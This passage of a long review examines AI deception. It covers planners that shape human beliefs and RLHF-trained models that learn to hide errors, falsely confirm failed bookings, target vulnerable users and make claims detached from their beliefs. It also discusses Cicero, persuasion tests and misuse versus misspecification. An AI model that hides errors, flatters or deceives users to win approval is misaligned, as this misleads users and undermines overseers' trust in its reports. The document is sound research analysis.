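The second inequality holds because the informed AI could always choose the naive policy. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also show that the naive AI falls short of the ideal by at most

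2γ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount applied to rewards at each further step, and ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ is the largest total difference between the two models' predictions for any situation. For γ = 0.95, as in their experiments, this is 760 times the difference between the models. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 20 at that discount, so the bound is uninformative once the difference exceeds about 0.026. It is reassuring only about people who are almost right.

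A second result gives a minimum for what the AI gains from knowing the human's model. Take the human's response to the naive policy, and let Δ be how much the AI could gain by switching to its own best reply, if she didn't react. She might react to a complete switch, so the AI mixes the two policies in proportions that leave her response unchanged. It then gains at least

Δ − γ*d*₁ / (1 − γ)² + (δ/2) × (*d*₁/*d*₂)

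*d*₁ measures how much the switch can really affect what happens next, *d*₂ is how large the human thinks that effect is, and δ is how strongly she prefers her present response to any other. For a given real effect, the guaranteed gain is larger when the human thinks the effect is small. The AI therefore has the most room to steer her where she most underestimates its influence. If the minimum is negative, it does not guarantee a gain.

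In simulations of a highway and of a game about gathering food and maintaining a shelter, informed AIs did considerably better than naive ones. When overriding carried only a small penalty, the naive AI did even worse than an AI that adopted the human's mistaken model, because the human kept overriding it and incurring the penalty.

The informed AI works around a false belief the human already holds rather than creating one, and the human knows what policy the AI will follow. But the AI can't correct the belief, because the framework doesn't include any action that changes the human's model. This planner could never find a solution like showing the driver the accident figures, even though that might be the best one.

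### Where assistance becomes manipulation

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion uses open arguments that other people can question, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. None of the objectives described above includes anything that measures openness. They also differ in whether they count the person's interests at all:

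- Christian's program uses the target's goals only to predict her plan. A designer could require that the plan really achieve her goals, or that every statement be true, but the program does neither.
- The rescuers' objective counts the whole team's results, so it can accept a loss to one teammate if the team gains more.
- Losey and Sadigh's robot uses the human's reward to predict her actions but doesn't try to increase it. The same equation makes her worse off with the plates and better off with the table.
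- The multi-view AI shares the human's reward, so it has no reason to exploit her, but it judges what is good for her by its own model.

Losey and Sadigh's game could be used to test whether a robot's influence is covert. The trusting and Bayesian humans differ only in whether they realise that the robot plans around their beliefs. If the robot's influence disappears when the Bayesian human replaces the trusting one, the influence depended on the human not realising this. By this test, the single plate is manipulative when she expects a low θ_r but not when she is very unsure, although she loses the same amount in both cases. A designer would therefore need to check separately for harm and for covertness.

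Designers can also build honesty into a planner's messages. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, had people teach a program a rule for sorting cards. Teachers tend to choose cards that resemble the rule and neglect those that would rule out alternatives. The program estimates what the teacher thinks it has learned. If the estimate differs enough from what it has actually learned, it tells the teacher, for instance, that they seem to be teaching it about shape but the rule could still be about fill.

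This is also belief shaping, since the program chooses the message partly to improve the teacher's next move. However, a message scores higher when it addresses a larger misunderstanding, and its content comes from the program's actual beliefs. In data from 30 participants, people chose significantly more informative cards with this program than with one that didn't model their beliefs. But the messages don't mention the bias they are meant to correct, so someone who requires complete openness might still object.

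## Deception that arises in training without being designed

Most of the systems described so far deceive because somebody wrote a planner that takes a person's beliefs into account. A system can also learn to deceive without an explicit mental model, and without anyone asking for it, when a developer trains it by reward and people's false beliefs happen to raise the reward.

### Training on human approval

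Many developers adjust language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. These scores depend on what the raters see, which can differ from what happened.

Suppose an assistant installs software for a user, who reads a log afterwards and approves or rejects the work. If the assistant reports every error, the installation succeeds 60% of the time and the user approves it 60% of the time, because the log shows which attempts failed. The assistant could instead suppress the error messages. It then has less to go on when something breaks, so only 50% of installations succeed. But the user approves all of these, and also approves 80% of the failures, because their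 logs look clean:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

Approval rises from 60% to 90% while the success rate falls, so training on approval pushes the assistant towards hiding errors. A more suspicious user might prevent this. If the user approves a share *q* of the hidden failures, hiding errors earns more approval than honest work when 0.5 + 0.5*q* is greater than 0.6, or when *q* is above 0.2. The user would therefore have to catch more than 80% of the hidden failures for honest work to score better.

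During training, the assistant in this example sometimes suppresses an error by chance, gets approval for the result, and becomes more likely to do it again. This happens even though nobody wrote a rule that permits falsehood, and it doesn't require the assistant to represent what the user believes.

### What raters cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general theory behind such cases. Their rater sees only some observations *o* of what the system did, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares two runs by the value they expect each to have. The probability of preferring *o* to *o*′ is

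1 / (1 + exp(−β[*V*(*o*) − *V*(*o*′)]))

where *V*(*o*) is the value the rater expects after seeing *o*, and β is how consistently they choose the run they think is better. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. The system therefore learns to maximise the value that the rater perceives instead of the real value.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both by comparison with a policy that is actually best. In *deceptive inflation*, the rater scores the system higher than that policy and also overestimates it more. The error-hiding assistant is an example. If a success counts as 1, the user overestimates its work by 0.4 on average, compared with 0 for the honest assistant.

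In *overjustification*, the system gives up some real value to stop the rater from underestimating its performance. The paper's example is a doctoral student who has an hour a week with a supervisor and uses all of it to prove how much work got done. The supervisor is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next, which would have been a better use of the hour.

They prove that if each state of the world always looks the same to the rater, a policy that is best in the rater's eyes but not in fact must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. These failures are judged relative to a policy that is best in fact but not in the rater's eyes.

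They also built a small simulation of the installation problem, in which the assistant can discard error messages. If a package is missing from the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed attempt. The assistant learned to hide errors when the rater assigned a low probability to hiding, and it switched between honest and deceptive behavior exactly where the theory predicted. This confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence about real raters, since the simulated rater was a formula.

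In one special case of the theory, the rater knows exactly what policy the system follows and reasons perfectly about it. This rater, who resembles the rational human in Losey and Sadigh's table-setting game, gives correct feedback on average even without seeing anything. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Someone rating a model partway through training can hardly know its policy, because the ratings are about to change it.

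A developer might instead tell the training program what the rater could and couldn't see. In four small tests, this produced the best policy three times, and standard training never did. It can't always work, because the ratings lack some of the information the program needs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the program can't work out from the ratings how much the rater values each case separately. If it guesses wrong, it may still learn to suppress errors.

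### Learning which users to deceive

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the idea on language models. (Anca Dragan, whose work on deceptive robot movements came up earlier, co-wrote this paper and the one by Lang and colleagues.) The researchers started with a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to other language models, which played users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. They then trained the model on the conversations with the most positive and most negative feedback, and repeated the cycle several times.

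In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. Over the course of training, it learned to respond in three ways:

- It said that the booking had gone through.
- It tried to put the user off the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.
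- It carried on as if it hadn't tried to book yet, and asked for more details.

The assistant's only outright lie is its claim that the booking had succeeded. Discouraging the user is closer to the belief shaping in the last section, because the assistant's message gets the user to drop a request it can't fulfil. But this behavior arose because training reinforced whatever had earned a thumbs up, not because a planner worked out the effect on the user's plans.

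In another setting, the model held therapy-like conversations in which only some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them from information about their character and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Tests on a random sample of users would mostly miss this. The model trained with this 2% share also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

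Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it made the model look safer on the standard tests. The second remedy was to use another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from learning to lie about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at spotting.

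Williams and colleagues also had one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful answer by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, so it would be a mistake to read these passages as the kind of deliberate white lie that Kambhampati imagines a personal assistant telling.

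The main weakness of these experiments is that all the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad behavior, so the results show what training does if such people exist, but not how common they are. The booking case requires the weakest assumption, since anyone who can't see that a booking failed might thank the assistant for it.

### A disputed test with real people

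Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to supply the missing human evidence. They paid people to check either a model's answers to questions about a long text, with three minutes per answer, or its computer programs, with ten minutes per program. After RLHF, the model was barely more accurate, but people approved its work more often. For questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

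These figures are no longer reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't redo the others, so the result is neither confirmed nor fully refuted.

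The critics don't deny that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll himself had worked on the study of simulated users. Their criticism bears mostly on the strength of the effect under ordinary training. A badly built reward can teach a model to fool its raters, but this doesn't establish how often a well-built one does.

### Claims that stop following beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training that rewards immediate user satisfaction affects a model's honesty. The researchers had two small language models act as shopping assistants. The user asks for a product with a certain feature, and the researchers control whether the assistant has information that the cheapest item has the feature, information that it lacks it, or no information either way. An honest answer is most likely to disappoint the user when the cheapest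 item lacks the feature.

For one of the models, the share of conversations in which the assistant claimed that the item had the feature changed as follows:

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the item had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased deception more when the assistant didn't know whether an item had a feature than when it knew the item lacked it. This is true of the odds, which their statistical test compares, and of the rise in percentage points. But the relative increase was larger when the assistant knew the item lacked the feature. False claims in that case became almost six times as common, while unsupported claims made without knowing became about four times as common. After training,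 the assistant usually told users that the item had the feature, even when it knew the item didn't.

To find out whether the model had become confused about the facts, they also asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to each answer as its belief. They then calculated

BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and the claims it makes. They named this the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. An honest speaker has an *r* near 1 and a consistent liar has an *r* near −1, so both have an index near 0. The index approaches 1 only when claims have nothing to do with beliefs.

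One study found that RLHF left the model's beliefs mostly intact but weakened the connection between those beliefs and its claims. The association between the facts the model had received and what it told the user fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The trained assistant is therefore hard to describe in the terms used for planners. A lying planner has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it, whereas the shopping assistant praises the item whether or not the praise is true. In any single conversation, the false belief a message would produce may well not be the reason the assistant chose it. False beliefs had their effect earlier, during training, when they left users satisfied and those users' ratings made this kind of answer more common.

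*AI Deception* (2025), a survey from Peking University and other institutions, uses a definition that covers such cases. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. The definition requires a causal link between the false belief and the sender's gain, but not intention. It includes the assistant that knows an item lacks the feature and sells it anyway. An assistant that doesn't know whether the item has the feature is harder to classify, because it has no settled belief for the user's to differ from.

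The experiments above are not enough to support the survey's further claim that deception is intrinsic to advanced intelligence and can't be removed without damaging a system's abilities. In each experiment, the deceptive behavior followed from a particular flaw in the score, and Lang and colleagues' theory predicts no incentive to deceive when raters can see everything that matters.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses the same kind of training, reinforcement learning over whole conversations, to make models less deceptive. It also compares five ways of measuring deception across four dialogue tasks. A measure based on the mismatch between beliefs and the truth correlated best with human judgments (0.79), compared with 0.61 for counting false statements. This fits the distinction between lying and deceiving made at the start, because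 a filter that checks only whether each sentence is true will miss some of what people regard as deceptive.

### Cicero

Meta presented Cicero in November 2022. It combined a planner with a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Human players often break their promises. The planner predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's. The language model then wrote messages based on the moves Cicero intended to make and the moves it wanted from the recipient. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players.

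Meta's researchers wanted Cicero to be honest. They said they had designed it never to betray an ally intentionally, because its messages matched its plans at the time, although those plans could change later. Peter Park and colleagues disagreed. Under their definition, which Lang and colleagues also use, a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England support there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed the promise.

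The agreement with Germany came before the promise to England, so a change of mind can't explain this exchange. But the planner may not have chosen the promise for its effect on England's beliefs. The language model was trained on messages by human players, many of whom lie, and it may have produced a typical Diplomacy message that didn't match the plan. Settling this would require knowing which intended moves the planner had passed to the language model when it wrote the promise.

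Cicero could still have misled other players even if every message had matched its current plan. A player who hears "I'll support you" plans for the next few turns, but Cicero recalculated its moves every turn, and nothing in its planning favored keeping a promise that was no longer useful. A rule that ties messages to present intentions doesn't require the speaker to predict whether those intentions will last, or to warn anyone when they change. To make Cicero reliable for its allies, designers would have had to make the planner give weight to keeping promises.

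### Whether language models plan over beliefs

A language model without Cicero's separate planner might still work out what someone believes and choose its words accordingly. Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), using a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of development and public trust. The target has its own preferences and knows only five of the nine effects. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal.

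Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target leans towards C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C makes AI less safe, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals everything good about B, the target chooses B. To win, the persuader has to disclose two of the facts the target is missing and withhold the other two. The rules don't allow false statements, so the game tests selective disclosure, not lying.

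The target was a program that always chose the best proposal given what it knew. It answered questions about its knowledge and preferences truthfully, but never volunteered anything. In the *revealed* condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader had to ask. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

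(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The factor (7/9)ⁿ is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that both useful ones come up among the rest. The whole expression peaks at about 7.5%, with six facts. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% for their tests.

One study compared 124 people with several language models, mainly OpenAI's o1-preview. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. In the hidden condition, people won 29%, while o1-preview did significantly worse than people and not significantly better than chance. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and no language model did so in more than 23%.

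This separates two abilities that the planners in earlier sections combine. In the revealed condition, o1-preview was like a planner that has been given a mental model and only needs to search for the right message, and it did this well. It failed when it first had to work out what the mental model should contain.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with human targets. In the second experiment, the researchers assigned the targets a set of preferences and paid them a bonus for choosing accordingly. In the third, the targets used their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

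| Target | What the persuader could see | People succeeded | o3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Nothing (hidden) | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Knowledge and preferences (revealed) | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Nothing (hidden) | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Knowledge and preferences (revealed) | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own preferences | Nothing (hidden) | 37% | 43% |
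| Person with their own preferences | Survey answers (revealed) | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 again failed in the hidden condition. It gave away more than twice as many facts per game as people did and asked fewer questions. With human targets, it still gave away many facts and asked few questions, but it did at least as well as human persuaders, and significantly better in the revealed condition.

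To see why, Moore and colleagues worked out how the program would have responded to the same messages. In the hidden condition with assigned preferences, o3 persuaded 51% of people with messages that would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Human persuaders showed a similar gap (34% and 2%). People must therefore have responded to something other than the carefully chosen facts the game was designed to reward. They may have volunteered information, gone along with the persuader when two options looked equally good, or changed their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, an argument that seems intended to change the target's values rather than fill a gap in their knowledge.

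Most of this persuasion did not harm its targets. When people were assigned preferences, their final choices were never worse for them than the program's choices would have been, and were better in 19% of games. Success in MindGames therefore does not measure deception. It shows that a model can change people's choices without first inferring their beliefs, and a model trained on approval could do the same with false claims.

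The human experiments are small, partly because the researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's preferences. They kept 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. The 94% figure comes from 18 games. When the researchers relaxed this rule, o3 no longer did significantly better in the revealed condition than in the hidden one, though it still outperformed people in the revealed condition.

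The reason o3 failed against the program is also uncertain. Moore and colleagues think o3 relies on associations between situations and successful arguments, and lacks a model of beliefs as causes of behavior. They acknowledge that limits on memory or multi-step planning, or an awkward partner that never volunteers information, could produce the same scores. They tested the April 2025 version of o3, so we can't infer from the result whether later models have the same weakness.

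Planners and persuasive language models need different tests for deception. An inspector can test a planner by changing its mental model of the listener or its objective. A language model may have no such mental model and still give false assurances that people act on. The inspector therefore has to compare the model's statements with the information it was given, as Liang and colleagues did, and then check what its listeners came to believe.

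## How misuse differs from misspecification

An assistant that learns to hide errors because users approve of clean logs isn't doing what its developer wanted. Chakraborti and Kambhampati consider a different case, in which a robot lies to a teammate because the team wants a quick search and the lie speeds it up. They argue that such deception goes beyond value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

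### The argument from 2019

Their argument has four steps.

1. Research on value alignment deals with bad behavior that occurs because somebody misspecified or misunderstood the objective of a task.
2. One proposed solution is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what people do and infers the objective behind it.
3. A designer can produce deception even with "precisely defined values or goals of the team".
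4. Inferring those goals more accurately therefore won't remove the deception. It calls for a debate about the ethics of human-machine interaction, not for new algorithms.

The search for false explanations supports step 3, since it works with any clear goal. Step 4 is weaker. If rescuers never lie to each other, even when lying would save time, a program watching them may infer that they value honesty, and a planner with honesty as an objective would stop lying. The argument shows that a planner with accurate goals can still deceive, but it leaves open whether accurate goals sometimes prevent deception.

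Chakraborti and Kambhampati also doubt that inverse reinforcement learning would work well in practice. Most real situations involve several people whose values conflict, and an observer can't tell which assumptions or biases led someone to act as they did.

The paper's abstract speaks of "models" that people misused, which could refer to any of three things:

- **The objective.** An author misspecifies it by failing to express what they wanted. They can also deliberately choose an objective that wrongs other people.
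- **The mental model.** A designer misspecifies it by getting a person's beliefs wrong. Someone misuses it by taking an accurate estimate of those beliefs and choosing a falsehood to suit them.
- **The whole system.** A designer misspecifies it by, for instance, accidentally leaving the truth rule out of an explanation program. Someone misuses it by turning a program built for honest explanations into one that misleads.

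The claim in the abstract is clearly right about the mental model, because a more accurate model makes lies more convincing. It is harder to assess for the objective, where researchers on value alignment usually look for the fault.

### A test for telling them apart

Let *R*(*a*) be the score the agent gives to a course of action *a*, and *U*(*a*) the score its author would give to the result. The agent chooses the action *a*\* that maximises *R*. The author's loss is

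max *U*(*a*) − *U*(*a*\*)

where the maximum is over everything the agent could have done. The objective is misspecified if it fails to express *U*, and the loss shows how much this matters in a given case.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a common form of misspecification, in which the objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that its designer cares about. The paper shows that when resources are limited, there are conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising any such incomplete objective will make the designer's overall utility arbitrarily low.

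In a case of misuse, the agent's author may lose nothing, because the loss falls on somebody else. This suggests testing whether the agent would still deceive if its objective expressed exactly what its author wanted. If it wouldn't, the cause is misspecification. If it would, and the deception wrongs or harms someone, it is misuse.

Suppose a rescue robot has to send its teammate a message before they divide up a floor to search. The search takes 46 minutes if the message is true and 42 if it is false. The robot's objective counts only minutes, so it lies. If the designer adds a penalty of *p* minutes for each false statement, the false message counts as 42 + *p* minutes, and the robot tells the truth whenever *p* is greater than 4.

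Whether the original objective was misspecified depends on how much delay its author would have accepted to avoid a lie:

| Delay the author would accept to avoid a lie | Author's cost for the truth | Author's cost for the lie | Author's loss when the robot lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 42 | 0 |
| 3 minutes | 46 | 45 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 46 | 52 | 6 |

The robot runs the same program in every row. An author who would have accepted a 10-minute search but forgot the penalty has misspecified the objective. An author who thought of the penalty and left it out to save 4 minutes got what they wanted, and this is misuse if the lie wrongs the teammate. The author in the middle row also left something out of the objective. The omission doesn't affect this search, but it would matter if the truthful message led to a 44-minute search.

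The teammate may value honesty differently. If he would accept a 10-minute delay to avoid being lied to, the lie leaves him 6 minutes worse off by his own reckoning, even when the author loses nothing. Someone can also wrong him in ways he wouldn't measure in minutes.

A penalty for false statements doesn't prevent all deception. Suppose the robot has walked through an area without searching it. It could truthfully say that it has been there and let the teammate infer that the area is clear. If the robot minimizes search time in minutes plus a penalty of 10 for lying, its total is 46 for the honest message, 52 for the lie and 43 for the misleading truth, so it misleads the teammate. An author who wanted no deception has still misspecified the objective.

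The author could close this gap by penalising every false belief that a message creates. The robot would then have to predict what the teammate will believe, using the same mental model of the teammate that a deceiver needs, and compare that prediction with its own model.

### How people misstate what they want

People often misspecify objectives because they are mistaken about the agent. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, explain this using the two models from the work on explanations. A person chooses a goal by using their model of the robot to predict what it will do, but the robot plans with its own model and may do something else.

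In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot takes the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea but didn't think to say so. Formally, a stated goal *G*ᴴ is misaligned with the real goal *G*\* if the robot has some plan that achieves *G*ᴴ but not *G*\*.

Suppose the user also describes how to make the tea: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and brew them. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can still use the description to find out what the user wants.

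1. It simulates the user's plan in its mental model of the user and lists the facts that would hold at the end. These include that there is tea, that the leaves are good and that the robot used the ladder. The real goal must be somewhere on this list.
2. If it can make the whole list true in some other way, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, such as whether the ladder matters, until it has a plan that is sure to satisfy the user or knows that none exists.

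Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on 25 standard planning problems, removing one fact at random from each goal. The program didn't need to ask any questions in 13 of the problems, but on small block-stacking problems it had to ask about most of the facts. The tests involved no human participants, and the researchers gave the program a ready-made mental model.

This method could prevent some lies. A designer could include the fact "nobody has been told anything false" in the robot's model. If the user imagined an honest plan, that fact would be on the list, and the robot would keep it true or ask before making it false. But if the user imagined a plan in which the robot lies to a colleague, the method would help the robot carry out that plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat developing moral agents as a separate problem, and their method makes no assumptions about which goals people should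 give. The method therefore corrects misspecification without preventing misuse, as one would expect from the 2019 argument.

Their follow-up paper, *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), extends the idea to rewards. A reward is misspecified if its author thinks it will lead to the expected behavior, but at least one policy that is optimal for the robot violates an expectation. The author may leave out an expectation because they believe the robot couldn't violate it. For example, they might not forbid a robot to jump onto the table if they think it can't jump. An author who never imagined that a robot could lie might leave out honesty for the same reason.

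The paper also argues that there may be no single "true" reward for the robot to discover. Suppose one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe state, and the supervisor has confused them. Any reward that she thinks is correct will make the robot press the wrong switch. This example assumes that she has to reward pressing a particular switch, since a reward for reaching the safe state would work in both models. It is still a good reason to define *U* by results, including what people end up believing, rather than by the actions an author expects.

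### Other definitions of misuse

Researchers at Google DeepMind use the word "misuse" more narrowly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk:

- In **misuse**, a user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- In **misalignment**, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
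- In **mistakes**, the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks** come from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, where changing one person's behavior or one system wouldn't have prevented the harm.

A developer who builds a lying rescue robot doesn't fit any of these categories. The first two require the harm to go against the developer's intent, the robot isn't making a mistake, and the developer could have prevented the lie without anyone else's help. Shah and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive. They group risks by the measures that could reduce them and concentrate on severe harm, so the gap makes sense in a plan written by a developer. It becomes a problem if someone uses their definition of misuse to decide whether a developer has misused its own system.

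Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define misuse as intentionally deploying AI to cause harm, and include corporations among those who might do so. Their definition covers a company that builds a program to swindle its customers, but not the designer of the rescue robot, who means no harm. They say a misused system may work exactly as designed, and they also describe misaligned systems as working "exactly as programmed", so the two categories differ in what people intended rather than in whether the system works as built.

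Another approach distinguishes accidents from attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message from Alice to Bob. A checksum, a number calculated from the message, can reveal accidental damage. To detect deliberate tampering by an outsider, Alice and Bob need a code based on a secret key. A lying robot is the sender, like Alice. Its false message passes both checks because it reaches Bob undamaged and really does come from the robot.

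*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) provides the closest match to the definition used here, and distinguishes misuse by users from misuse by designers. The lying robot is a case of misuse by its designer if the lie wrongs someone.

### Whether an objective without honesty is incomplete

The main objection to the 2019 argument is that a precise objective can still be incomplete. "Finish the search as quickly as possible" is precise but leaves out everything except time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, honesty would be another attribute the objective omits, which would make the lying robot an ordinary alignment failure.

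Rewards often omit things their designers care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts, which rarely cover everything that matters to the parties. People who draft contracts fail to foresee some circumstances, and some terms would cost too much to enforce. Similarly, designers can't anticipate every situation or turn every aim into a reward that a program can learn from.

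An objective can be incomplete only relative to what somebody wants. An objective that omits honesty is misspecified if the robot's author wanted honesty, but not if the author considered honesty and preferred to save 4 minutes. If we also called an objective misspecified for leaving out what the author *should* have wanted, or what the teammate wanted, then a burglar whose robot picks locks as instructed would have misspecified its objective too. We could then no longer use the word to distinguish cases where the objective should be corrected from cases where the burglar should be stopped.

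This reply succeeds, but the objection still applies to some of Chakraborti and Kambhampati's examples. For instance, the rescuer who falsely calls an area clear could be injured on her way there, which would leave it unsearched. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this, and the team considers an unsearched area as bad as a 100-minute delay. With the times from the earlier example, the expected total is then 42 + 0.05 × 100 = 47 minutes for the lie and 46 for the truth. A planner that took this risk into account would tell the truth even with no penalty for lying. The deception here comes from misspecification, because the team wanted to find victims and the objective counted only time.

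A lie counts as misuse only if it is still the best option after the objective includes everything its author cares about. White lies about a plan that is in fact the best one are more likely to meet this condition, although they can also have drawbacks that a simple objective leaves out.

Many designers will never have thought about honesty, so they will have neither forgotten nor rejected it. One can show them the lie and ask whether they would have wanted it. Their answers may be self-serving, especially after someone has complained, so it helps to look at how they built the program. A designer has to change the explanation search before it will produce falsehoods, and such a change is good evidence of intent. A missing penalty for falsehoods is much weaker evidence, since leaving it out takes no action.

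### Benevolence, profit and approval

Kambhampati describes a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to get them to eat healthily. The good intention behind the lies doesn't determine whether they are misuse or misspecification. If the owner asked to be tricked, it is doubtful whether the assistant wrongs them. If the manufacturer decided that owners need tricking, the lies are misuse if the owner has a right not to be deceived. If nobody wanted the lies and the assistant started telling them because its objective counted only healthy meals, the cause is misspecification.

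Shah and colleagues give a similar example on a larger scale. An AI system designs a city in which every neighbourhood has the same layout. It fabricates polls showing public support and hides negative feedback because it believes people would agree if they knew better. The researchers classify this as misalignment because the developers didn't want it. If a mayor had ordered the false polls against the developers' wishes, the researchers would have to call it misuse, although the public would have been deceived in the same way.

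The word "misused" may not fit the benevolent cases, because it implies that somebody has done something wrong, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati leave open whether lying for the greater good is acceptable. If a white lie is acceptable, telling it is a use of the system rather than a misuse. They show that the deception doesn't have to come from a misspecified objective, but calling it misuse requires a further ethical argument.

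Commercial products complicate the test because the maker and the customer want different things. Chakraborti and Kambhampati expect many devices to have a built-in tendency to maximise the maker's profit. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely says that a cheap item is out of stock to get the customer to buy a more profitable one. Its objective expresses what the maker wanted, so the maker hasn't misspecified it. The customer, who thought the assistant was working for them, could reasonably call it misaligned. Both descriptions can be true, so calling a product "aligned" is not very informative without specifying whom it is aligned with.

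The test is hardest to apply to systems trained on approval. A developer who wanted accurate answers but rewarded answers that people liked has misspecified the objective. In an experiment Shah and colleagues describe, a user asked a language model to comment on an argument and said whether they liked the argument. The model's evaluation agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters may have rewarded agreement during training, and they count such behavior as misalignment. They consider a system to cause harm "knowingly" if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, even if the system couldn't state that reason.

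By the test above, this behavior should disappear if the training rewarded what the developer wanted. But the developer may not know how to do that, because nobody can directly reward accuracy when the raters can't recognise it. The deception then comes from a misspecification that the developer knows about but can't yet correct.

Misspecification can turn into misuse. A developer who learns that a system flatters or deceives people and keeps selling it has chosen to accept the deception, even if they still wish the system were honest. If the developer wanted to keep people using the product, rewarded the system for winning their approval, and didn't care whether its answers were true, that was misuse from the start.

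### Remedies and responsibility

Shah and colleagues claim that examining a model is enough to assess misalignment, but that assessing misuse requires looking at how people use the system. The claim about misalignment seems too strong for planners. An inspector who reads the rescue robot's objective can predict that it will lie, but needs evidence of the author's intentions to tell whether the author forgot the penalty or left it out deliberately.

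The answer determines which remedy could work:

- If the author forgot honesty, they can add a penalty or use a method like Mechergui and Sreedharan's to find out what else the objective leaves out.
- If the developer trained the system on feedback from people who couldn't see what it did, the developer needs better oversight. Shah and colleagues propose using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems.
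- If a user orders the lies, the developer can train the system to refuse, monitor how people use it and restrict who has access.
- If the developer wants the lies, these measures won't help, because the developer controls them. Somebody outside the company has to inspect the system or stop its use.

The distinction also affects who is to blame. A designer who forgot to include honesty was careless, but one who left it out on purpose is responsible for the deception itself. When a user turns an honest system into a deceptive one, the user bears most of the blame, though the designer may have made that change too easy.

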